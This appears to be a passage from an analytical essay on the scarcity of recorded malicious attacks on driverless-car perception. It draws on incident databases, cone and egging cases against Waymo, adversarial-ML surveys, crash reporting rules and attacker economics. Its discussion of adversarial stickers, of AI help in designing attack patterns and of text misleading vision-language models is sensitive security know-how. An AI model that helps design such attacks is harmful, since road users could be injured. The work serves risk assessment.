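In the invented example of the ten bad junctions, twenty well-placed stickers a year cause as many crashes as all the natural errors in the region. A limited search for real cases found nobody who had maliciously used a sticker, a false sign or a painted line to make a car misread the road. It did find many people who stop driverless cars by cruder means, such as using a traffic cone or their own bodies.

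### Looking for a malicious misreading

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. On 6 December 2026, two web searches for entries in the database found researchers' tests and natural misreadings, but no real-world attack on a vehicle's reading of signs or lane markings. The searches did not query the database directly, so they could have missed an entry with unexpected wording.

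The AI Incident Database covers two of the best-known tests of attacks on vehicle perception. It holds a press report of McAfee's experiment with tape on a speed limit sign, and its entry *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* covers Tencent's stickers on the road. The editors have since downgraded the Tencent entry from an incident to an "issue" because it does not meet their current criteria, but the page still lists Tesla drivers as allegedly harmed.

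The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that defines incidents differently. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a Tesla drove into a giant photo of a road. The monitor classes this as an AI incident and lists injury and death among the types of harm. Anyone who counted incidents of fooled cars without reading the entries would include a staged test.

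Counts from such databases can also be too low. The AI Incident Database accepts a new incident only if somebody has reported it elsewhere. It groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one, as "variants". Thirty similar attacks on one company's cars could therefore appear as a single incident.

In 2019, Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research team, told the Australian technology publication Information Age that there was no evidence of anyone using attacks like those his team was developing against cars in the real world. He thought such attacks were "probably a good decade out", which would be around 2029.

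Povolny reasoned that attackers had little motive, because making one car crash with a few stickers may injure a person but gains the attacker little and reveals the method. He expected this to change once an attacker could damage many vehicles in a fleet at once and disrupt, for example, a whole supply chain. Fleets have grown since 2019, but stickers are still poorly suited to stopping an entire fleet.

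Povolny also argued that researchers and criminals always look at the same kinds of targets, so interest from one group indicates interest from the other. Researchers have been publishing physical attacks on road signs since 2017, but the record does not yet support his claim for these targets. McAfee sells security products, and the journalist attended its conference as the company's guest. The company had good reason to mention a real attack if it knew of one, so Povolny's statement that there was no evidence of any is more credible than the forecast.

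### Thirty eggings in Denver

In autumn 2026, a man in Denver repeatedly trapped Waymo cars and threw eggs at them. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a press account of the police report. The man stopped his Toyota in front of a Waymo and placed orange cones from his boot around it so that it could not leave. Sometimes he threw the eggs from inside his own car.

Waymo started service in the city in September and had counted at least 30 of these episodes by late November. A company investigator had reported seven of them to the police. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, dates all seven to October.

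Waymo put the cleaning cost at about $2,000 and had to take the cars out of service for a time. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it thought that without damage there was probably no crime. Waymo says there was damage. Officials were still investigating in early December, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The police have photographs and video of the man and traced the Toyota to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers, but they have not identified him.

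The cars seem to have read the scene correctly, since there really were a car in front of them and cones around them. Tangermann writes, without giving a source, that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter, but later in the same article attributes the trick to cones blocking the cameras. Blocked cameras are a less likely explanation in Denver, where the man put the cones on the road. If the first explanation is right, the cones worked like a well-made fake sign, which a car can read accurately even though its message is false. Cones might also briefly stop a human driver, who could get out and move them.

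Waymo had the opposite problem when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Making the cars react more cautiously to cones should reduce such natural errors, but it also makes the cars easier to trap.

One man interfered with Waymo's cars at least 30 times in about three months, more than the twenty a year in the invented example. Only the frequencies are comparable, because the accounts mention no injuries and stopping a car in a city street is very different from hiding a stop sign at a fast junction. The frequencies suggest that if sticker attacks are rare, the reason is something other than a lack of people persistent enough to repeat an attack week after week.

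A total that depends on one person is also hard to turn into a rate. Thirty episodes in three months works out to 120 a year, but the 2027 total could be zero if the police find the man in December, or several hundred if others copy him. Cox's objection to fixed attack probabilities applies here even though the man in Denver may never have thought about Waymo's defences.

### Cones on bonnets in San Francisco

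Activists in San Francisco had used cones differently three years earlier. Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group Safe Street Rebel posted a video in July 2023 showing how to disable a driverless taxi by placing a cone on its bonnet. The group was campaigning against the expansion of Waymo and its competitor Cruise, which belonged to General Motors.

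It is unclear whether the cars misread anything. The broadcaster KQED asked both companies why a cone could disable their cars, and neither responded. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The cone blocked a sensor, and the car refused to drive partly blind.
- The car correctly detected an object on its own bonnet and stopped as a precaution.
- The software placed the cone on the road just ahead of the car, and the car waited for it to go away.

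Only the third would be a misreading, and an unusual one, because the car would identify the cone correctly but get its location wrong. In all three cases, the car would stay where it was until someone removed the cone. The protests were real-world attacks, because the activists meant to obstruct the cars, and they are the closest recorded case to a malicious attack on perception. The companies could use their own logs to determine whether the protests were attacks on perception.

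A cone on a bonnet disables only that car, whatever software the others run. According to KQED, Waymo had about 100 cars on San Francisco's streets at any time, and Cruise had 300 at night before regulators made it halve its fleet. To stop a tenth of those 400 cars, activists would have had to find 40 of them and put a cone on each. They did not need to know how the cars recognise objects, and they could see at once whether the cone had worked.

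### When standing still is dangerous

Some people interfere with vehicles without using any equipment. The Denver weekly Westword mentions reports of Californians who stood in the road to block Waymo's cars or parked their own cars around them, and notes that Waymo sued two Bay Area residents in 2024. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped out several times in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped each time, and a Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes.

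The Cybercab detected a person who appeared without warning and braked in time, as its designers would have wanted. The man exploited this behavior. Many human drivers would also have braked the first time, but by the third they might have driven away or called the police.

Stopping has worse consequences when the person outside is hostile and there is a passenger in the car. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside* describes an attack in San Francisco on 9 May 2026. Two men stopped a Waymo, and one grabbed its bumper. The car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. Waymo's remote staff declined the passenger's request to move the car. He reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had been afraid the men would kill him. The entry's only source is a *San Francisco Chronicle*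 report.

OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), posted two months earlier, covers similar attacks by people hostile to AI. According to its AI-written summary, passengers were trapped because the car was programmed to be cautious and a person had no way to override it. There is no sign in either case that the car misread the scene. The usual rule is not to drive when somebody is as close as a man holding the bumper.

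No reliable account confirms that anyone has robbed a robotaxi passenger, though robbery would be an obvious next step for criminals. Gazetteer SF, a local news outlet, looked for reports of passengers being robbed or violently assaulted and found none, but it did find several cases of harassment. In one, men jumped on a car, and the passengers got out and were then locked out. In another, people drew on a car with paint pens while a man and his dog sat inside.

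These cases matter to the argument from tolerance because they show that a fallback may not work equally well against attacks and natural errors. As a fallback, stopping lowers the conditional harm of many natural errors, because a car that waits in a quiet street for a few minutes usually only delays its passenger. But stopping can raise the conditional harm of an attack, because every extra minute adds to the passenger's danger.

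Carscoops quotes a post on X that calls the inability to escape such people a probable design flaw. Fixing it would be difficult because a car allowed to drive off when somebody touches it would have to distinguish an attacker from a drunk, a child or a police officer, and a mistake could kill someone. It might be safer to let remote staff reverse the car slowly when the cameras show a clear way out, but they would need to respond within seconds, which they couldn't always do during the power cut in San Francisco.

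### Simple tactics against other AI systems

People who attack other AI systems also seem to prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) collected evidence for this from universities and companies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would alter a model's answer, and it is the standard tool for designing adversarial examples on a known model. In the few recorded failures that Apruzzese and colleagues knew of, the attackers had guessed or followed a rule of thumb.

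They present three case studies of online threat detection. The first is about Facebook's defences against spam, which are more complex than the system usually described in research papers, where a single classifier examines a post and the sender sees the verdict at once. A spammer on Facebook may get no clear answer about what the system decided or why. The second looks at phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers found no evidence of adversarial examples among pages that had confused a security company's detector. The third is about a competition to evade machine-learning detectors, in which time and expert knowledge of the subject helped contestants devise attacks that needed few queries.

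These cases are not a representative sample of crime. Two of them each come from a single company, and competition contestants are not criminals. The people who sorted the confusing phishing pages might also never have seen a page that fooled the detector completely.

Road attacks are easier than online fraud in one respect and riskier in another. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example. Fraudsters need this variety because a defender who has seen one attack will block its copies. Someone who attacks a single junction needs only one sticker that works on the passing cars, and so largely avoids this expense. But they have to go to the junction, where every passing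 robotaxi has cameras, while a fraudster can work from another country.

Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when outsiders may not know whether their input had any effect, when, or why. This may help explain why people use cones. Suppose somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign and a robotaxi stops there anyway. The sticker may have failed, or the car may have missed the sign and stopped because its map showed one. The attacker can't tell which, so they don't know what to change. With a cone, they can see the effect within seconds. Secrecy is not a complete explanation, because anyone can read the source code of openpilot, a driver-assistance program that Apruzzese and colleagues list as an open system, and the search found no malicious attack on that either.

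The research literature is a poor guide to what criminals do. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% reported experiments on benchmarks. Forecasts were also a poor guide. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data (data that an attacker has tampered with). At the end of 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues still described the recorded accounts of real failures as few.

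### Counting attacks by asking people

Raff and colleagues begin their case against robust models with two failures that involved no adversarial machine learning. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages, and Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas. The researchers attribute both failures to ordinary people trying to confuse the systems or find flaws in them. This fits Tay, but the Google case looks more like a natural error, since nothing suggests that anyone designed the photographs to fool the classifier. Even specialists can find it hard to tell natural errors from deliberate attacks after the fact.

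Raff and colleagues also take the most prevalent attacks that the literature presents as "real-world" and use them as case studies for cheaper remedies. Attacks drawn from the literature cannot show how often criminals strike, because criminals rarely publish their attacks as researchers do. It also matters who carried out a "real-world" attack and whether they meant harm, because an attack outside the laboratory may still be an experiment, as Tencent's and McAfee's were.

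Surveys can uncover incidents that nobody has published. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked people who work with AI in industry 43 questions. Most were about the respondents' projects, including who outside the company could see the training data, supply inputs or query the model. The researchers also asked whether respondents had ever encountered an attack, what it consisted of, and how likely they thought they were to notice one.

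All six kinds of attack the researchers considered were possible in some real projects, but academic papers often assumed that attackers had too much access. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its answers or not reach it at all. Vehicles don't fit this pattern well, because anyone can place an input in front of a car's camera, but usually only someone inside the car can see which sign it has read.

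According to the 2024 paper, an earlier survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues found real-world cases of both poisoning and evasion. In evasion, somebody alters the input to a finished model, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. By contrast, Raff and colleagues note that one review of the literature on poisoning identified no real-life examples, and that another, on attacks against recommender systems, documented none. The survey therefore found at least one kind of attack that a review of published work had missed. Grosse and colleagues still describe the number of incidents reported so far as low.

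The 2024 survey had 271 participants, of whom 70 answered only some of the questions. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI practitioners, including one devoted to security, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented. Participants answered anonymously, which may have made them more candid but also makes their accounts hard to verify.

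Participants could report only the attacks they had noticed, and many companies are poorly equipped to notice any. Apruzzese et al. and Raff et al. both cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to questions about adversarial machine learning. Only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

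## What the scarcity of recorded attacks shows

The lack of recorded malicious attacks on sign reading since 2017 could mean that such attacks are rare or that people overlook them. At least five explanations are possible, and each predicts something besides a lack of reports.

| Explanation | What else it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a motive | Little deliberate interference with automated cars of any kind | People have often trapped and blocked driverless cars |
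| Cruder methods do the same job | Many cones and blockades, few stickers | Fits the record for people who want to stop a car |
| Too few cars act on signs without a driver | Attacks start as driverless fleets grow, in the cities where they work | Too early to tell |
| Attacks fail on production cars | Failed attempts, and more false signs than hidden ones | In tests, most hiding attacks failed and most false signs worked; nobody has reported failed attempts on public roads |
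| People mistake attacks for ordinary errors | Clusters of misreadings at one sign, which end when somebody cleans or replaces it | Unknown without operators' data |

The man in Denver shows that some people have a motive, but few may want to injure strangers by hiding a stop sign. The small number of driverless cars can't fully explain the scarcity of recorded attacks either, because many ordinary cars already set their speed from signs.

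The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If people use cones because they are easier than stickers, better stickers will change little. If there have been too few driverless cars to attack, attacks could begin within a few years without any change in technology. If attacks tend to go unrecorded, they may already have begun.

### After a crash at an altered sign

If a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign and drive through the junction, usually nothing happens. Even at the ten worst sites in the invented region, 99 in 100 misreadings end harmlessly and leave no crash to report.

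The main federal record of a crash in the United States is likely to be a report under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Manufacturers and operators must report a crash within five days of learning of it if automation at Level 2 or above was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious. An outcome is serious if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed. At Level 3 and above, a crash also counts if a vehicle had to be towed away, and companies report many lesser collisions monthly.

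The order does not cover a car that only displays the speed limit, or one whose automation controls speed but not steering. But a car counts as involved if its braking contributed to somebody else's collision, so a false sign that makes a car stop suddenly and causes a pile-up behind it could lead to a report.

Companies must update nine items in these reports when they learn something new. Eight cover details such as the damage, the airbags and whether the automation was on. The ninth is a written narrative, which is the natural place to mention a sticker on a sign, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. The order does not require anyone to inspect the sign.

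A sticker may also be gone before anyone looks for it. Companies once had to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency relaxed this deadline partly because its own follow-up often began several days later. Before the first version of the order in June 2021, NHTSA relied on quarterly reports, which manufacturers filed only if somebody alleged a defect and which did not identify vehicles with automation. An attack was therefore even less likely to appear in a federal record for about four of the nine years since 2017.

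A series of similar crashes attracts more attention. NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai and its openpilot software after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Nothing suggests that anyone attacked those cars. But if somebody moved a sticker from junction to junction and one model kept crashing, investigators would probably also examine the software first. If several models crashed at the same junction, they would probably start with its layout.

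The car's own data could show whether someone had tampered with a stop sign if the car kept images of it. A log that records only "no stop sign detected" would look the same after glare as after an attack. The fleet's history would be more useful. If cars had read a sign correctly on 500 passes and then one model missed it on every later pass, in any light, something about the sign must have changed. A robotaxi operator with a map of stop signs could search for such changes automatically. But the maker of a privately owned car may never receive the data, and a road worker who wipes off what looks like graffiti destroys the evidence.

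Inspecting signs at random would achieve little. If the invented region has twenty attacks a year and each sticker stays up for four days, then on average only 0.2 of its 10,000 signs are altered at any moment.

The probability that an attack ends up in a public record is therefore the product of several steps. Suppose that:

- three attacks in ten cause an event that somebody has to report;
- in three in ten of those cases, somebody examines the sign before the sticker is gone;
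- three in ten of those people realise that the sticker was aimed at cars;
- four in ten of their findings become public.

Multiplied together, these invented numbers give about 1%, so 99 attacks in 100 would go unrecorded even though none of the numbers is extreme. An activist who films an attack and posts the video bypasses every step, so the record is much better evidence about attackers who want publicity than about those who don't.

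### How many attacks could have gone unrecorded

Zero reports can still limit how common attacks have been. Let r be the number of attacks a year, d the probability that somebody recognises and reports an attack, and T the number of years without a report. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the number reported in T years follows a Poisson distribution with average rdT, and the probability of no reports at all is

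e^(−rdT)

The largest r that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies e^(−rdT) = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper limit is

r ≈ 3/(dT)

Surgeons use the same rule. As Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its risk could still be as high as 3/n, provided that n is above 30. For nine years without a recorded attack, the limits are:

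| Share of attacks that somebody recognises and reports | Upper limit on attacks a year |
|---|---|
| All | 0.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 333 |

In the invented region, twenty well-placed attacks a year would cause as many crashes as natural errors do. If people recognise more than one attack in 60, nine years without a report rule out attacks at that rate. If the records cover ten such regions, each with twenty attacks a year, recognising one in 600 is enough to rule it out. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against frequent attacks everywhere than against frequent attacks in one region.

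The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits out of caution can backfire when the numbers go into a decision, and recommends combining the zero with whatever else is known. For example, a planner might initially expect two attacks a year, use an exponential distribution to describe the uncertainty about that rate, and think that people recognise one attack in 100. Nine years without a report would then lower the planner's expectation only to 1.7 attacks a year, compared with 0.1 if people recognised every attack.

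The difference affects what the planner should buy. In the earlier example, inspecting the ten worst sites prevented more crashes than spending the same money on better sign reading only if attacks exceeded five a year. A planner who uses the limit of 33 buys inspections, while one who uses 1.7 buys better sign reading and prevents more crashes on average.

The problem remains even when the analysis starts from no particular expectation, because there are several standard ways to represent ignorance. If one attack in 100 is recognised, a uniform prior gives an average of 11 attacks a year, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that.

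The limit also applies only to the past nine years, and driverless cars were scarce for most of that time. Suppose that they have accumulated 6,000 vehicle-years on the road (an invented figure) and that attacks increase in proportion to the fleet. If people recognise every attack, the limit is then 3/6,000, or one attack per 2,000 vehicle-years. For the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, the limit would be ten attacks a year, 30 times the figure of 0.33. If people recognise one attack in 100, it would be 1,000 a year.

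Better detection would narrow the range quickly. If operators searched their data for road signs that cars had suddenly stopped recognising, and this caught half of all attacks, one year without a detected attack would lower the upper limit to six attacks a year. With only one attack in 100 detected, the limit is still 33 a year after nine years without a detection.

### Attackers who need to make a profit

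Economics gives a reason to expect few attacks, whatever the state of the records. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users escape harm although they choose weak passwords and ignore warnings. Their answer is that an attacker who goes after a large population needs to make money on average, and many tricks that work on some people lose money over the whole population. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's expected profit from N people is

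(1 − s) × Σ qᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here, s is the probability that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, qᵢ is the probability that person i falls for it, Gᵢ is the gain if they do, and C(N) is the cost of attacking everyone.

Their best example is using a dog's name as a password. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name for online banking, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account per million people attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all reach the same accounts and share the proceeds. If each account holds $100, each attacker makes a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. People with terrible passwords are safe because there are too few of them to be worth finding.

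A profitable attack can also go unused because another one pays better. Florêncio and Herley describe an elegant attack that makes a European card terminal accept a wrong PIN. Thieves had little use for it because the same terminals accepted American cards that needed no PIN. Similarly, someone who can put a bag over a stop sign does not need a sticker that makes a vehicle misread it.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that attacks which need physical proximity do not scale, because getting close to a million people takes far more effort than getting close to one. This applies only partly to stickers, since a sticker can affect every car that passes it without further effort from the attacker, but each new junction requires another trip.

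Online criminals also have trouble finding good targets. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Good targets are much easier to find on the road. In the invented region, one site in 1,000 is among the worst, so the trait needs to be only about 50 times as common at those sites as at others. Fast crossing traffic might be such a trait, and it is much easier to observe than a bank balance because anyone can see it from the pavement.

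Attackers who want money probably leave road signs alone because it is hard to profit from tampering with them. A stranger's crash earns the attacker nothing. Insurance fraud requires the attacker to be in the collision, and there are easier ways to stage a crash. An exception might be someone who has bet against an operator's shares, because one well-filmed failure could be enough to profit from, and the average result over many attempts would hardly matter.

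### Attackers who want disruption

Florêncio and Herley say their model leaves out revenge, curiosity and the desire for fame. People who interfere with robotaxis appear to act more from motives like these than for money. The man in Denver paid for the eggs and, as far as anyone knows, earned nothing. Herley notes that attackers with no financial aim often succeed as soon as they get in, and he leaves open which targets are most at risk from them.

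The averages matter less to an attacker with a grudge, who needs to succeed at only one junction, even if the same effort would not be worthwhile for a thousand others. Targets are also easy to find, because robotaxis are conspicuous and operate in a limited number of cities. In Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who has to put effort into each victim needs value that is visible and concentrated in a few places.

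The comparison with easier methods also applies to attackers who aren't seeking money. Somebody who wants to stop a car will prefer a cone to a sticker because a cone is easier to use. The economic argument therefore explains quite well the lack of sticker attacks by protesters and vandals. It is weaker for anyone who wants to cause a crash and avoid suspicion, because a cone can't do that and a bag is easy to spot. The scarcity of attacks by that small group depends on how many such people there are, which the economic argument does little to explain.

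### Nine quiet years for Hyundai and Kia

Attackers commonly ignore known weaknesses. USENIX's *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites research in which the top 10% of software vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of the attacks on a million internet users. Someone who assumed that a vulnerability with few early attacks would remain little used would usually be right, but would badly underestimate the few that later attracted many attacks.

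Many Hyundai and Kia models sold in the United States lacked a standard immobilizer, a device that stops an engine from starting without the right key. In the 2015 model year, immobilizers were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' model lines but on only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study by HLDI, an American insurance research body. The oldest vehicles in the study are from the 2011 model year, but thieves seem to have made little use of the weakness until 2020, about nine years later.

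In the first half of 2020, insurers received about 1.0 theft claim per 1,000 insured Hyundais and Kias, roughly the same as for other makes. In the first half of 2023, they received 11.2, according to HLDI data reported by the broadcaster KRDO. For the vehicles most at risk, the rate at times exceeded 37 claims per 1,000 vehicles a year. The cars had not become easier to steal, and HLDI attributes the rise partly to social media videos that showed people how to steal them.

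A projection from the record of early 2020 would have been too low by a factor of 11 within three years. A similar rise would increase sticker attacks from 0.33 a year to 3.7, or from 33 a year to about 370.

The comparison with car theft has limits. Thieves get a car they can drive or sell, an incentive that people using stickers don't have. One theft method worked on many models, whereas only two of 30 combinations of sticker and sign function worked in the car park tests. A thief also knows within a minute whether the method has worked. Placing cones on bonnets is more like the thefts, because people can learn the trick from a video and see the result at once.

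The slow repair may be the most relevant part for privately owned cars. Hyundai and Kia began offering a software upgrade in February 2023, but by December 2024 only 41% of eligible Hyundais had it. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reported 53% fewer theft claims for upgraded vehicles, and a later HLDI analysis found 46% fewer. HLDI thinks the gap narrowed because thieves were losing interest in these makes. By the end of 2024, claims for eligible vehicles had fallen by about 70% from their peak, but were still around 10 or 11 per 1,000.

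Upgraded cars also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged them before finding out that the method no longer worked. Stickers that fail would do less damage, but people who don't know about a fix could likewise keep putting them up.

### What could raise the rate

More driverless cars would give attackers more targets and remove the driver who now corrects many errors. They would also put more cameras on the road, so people might recognise a larger share of attacks. For the first few years, it would then be hard to tell how much of a rise in reports came from more attacks and how much from better recognition.

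An AI system that writes and runs code could plausibly already do most of the work of designing a pattern for people who lack the skill. On the illustrative scale used earlier, a sticker attack scored 11 points, 6 of them for expertise. Without those 6 it would score 5, in the easiest class along with the bag. The attacker would still need a car to test the pattern on and have to visit the junction, so I expect such help to matter less here than in online crime, where those obstacles don't exist. Attacking cars that drive with vision-language models could take even less skill, since written words can mislead them.

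A first publicised success could matter more than either. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra studied security alerts from more than 900 companies in 2006 and 2007. Attacks spread about 12 days sooner when somebody had published a software vulnerability immediately instead of reporting it privately. They put the daily risk of a first attack on a given company at about 50% higher. Converting their model's coefficient in the usual way gives about 64%. The total volume of attacks was slightly lower, perhaps because defenders also reacted faster.

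The research on road signs has been public for nine years without having this effect. Unlike a research paper, the Hyundai and Kia videos gave viewers a method they could copy on a car in their own street. A video of a named car model driving past a stop sign, with a pattern to download, would come much closer to those videos.

### Rare attacks and severe ones

The empty record contains no information about how much damage a successful attack would do. It limits only how often attacks have happened, and that limit depends on severity, because people are more likely to investigate a disaster than a near miss. With invented recognition rates, nine years without a report give these limits:

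| Crashes per attack | Share of attacks recognised | Upper limit on attacks a year | Upper limit on crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 333 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 in 10 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Even the largest figure in the last column is well below the 200 crashes a year that natural errors cause in the invented region. Hidden attacks can be numerous only if most of them do little harm, because somebody would have noticed a large number of very harmful ones. This is better support for the view that attacks have added little risk so far than the number of reports alone.

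The scarcity of recorded attacks doesn't show how bad the worst attack could be. Suppose that, on average once in 20 years, somebody alters the signs at all ten of the region's worst junctions for four days and causes 100 crashes. Even if every such attack were detected, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in nine years. These attacks would add an average of five crashes a year, or 2.5% of the natural total, but all 100 crashes from an attack would happen within four days.
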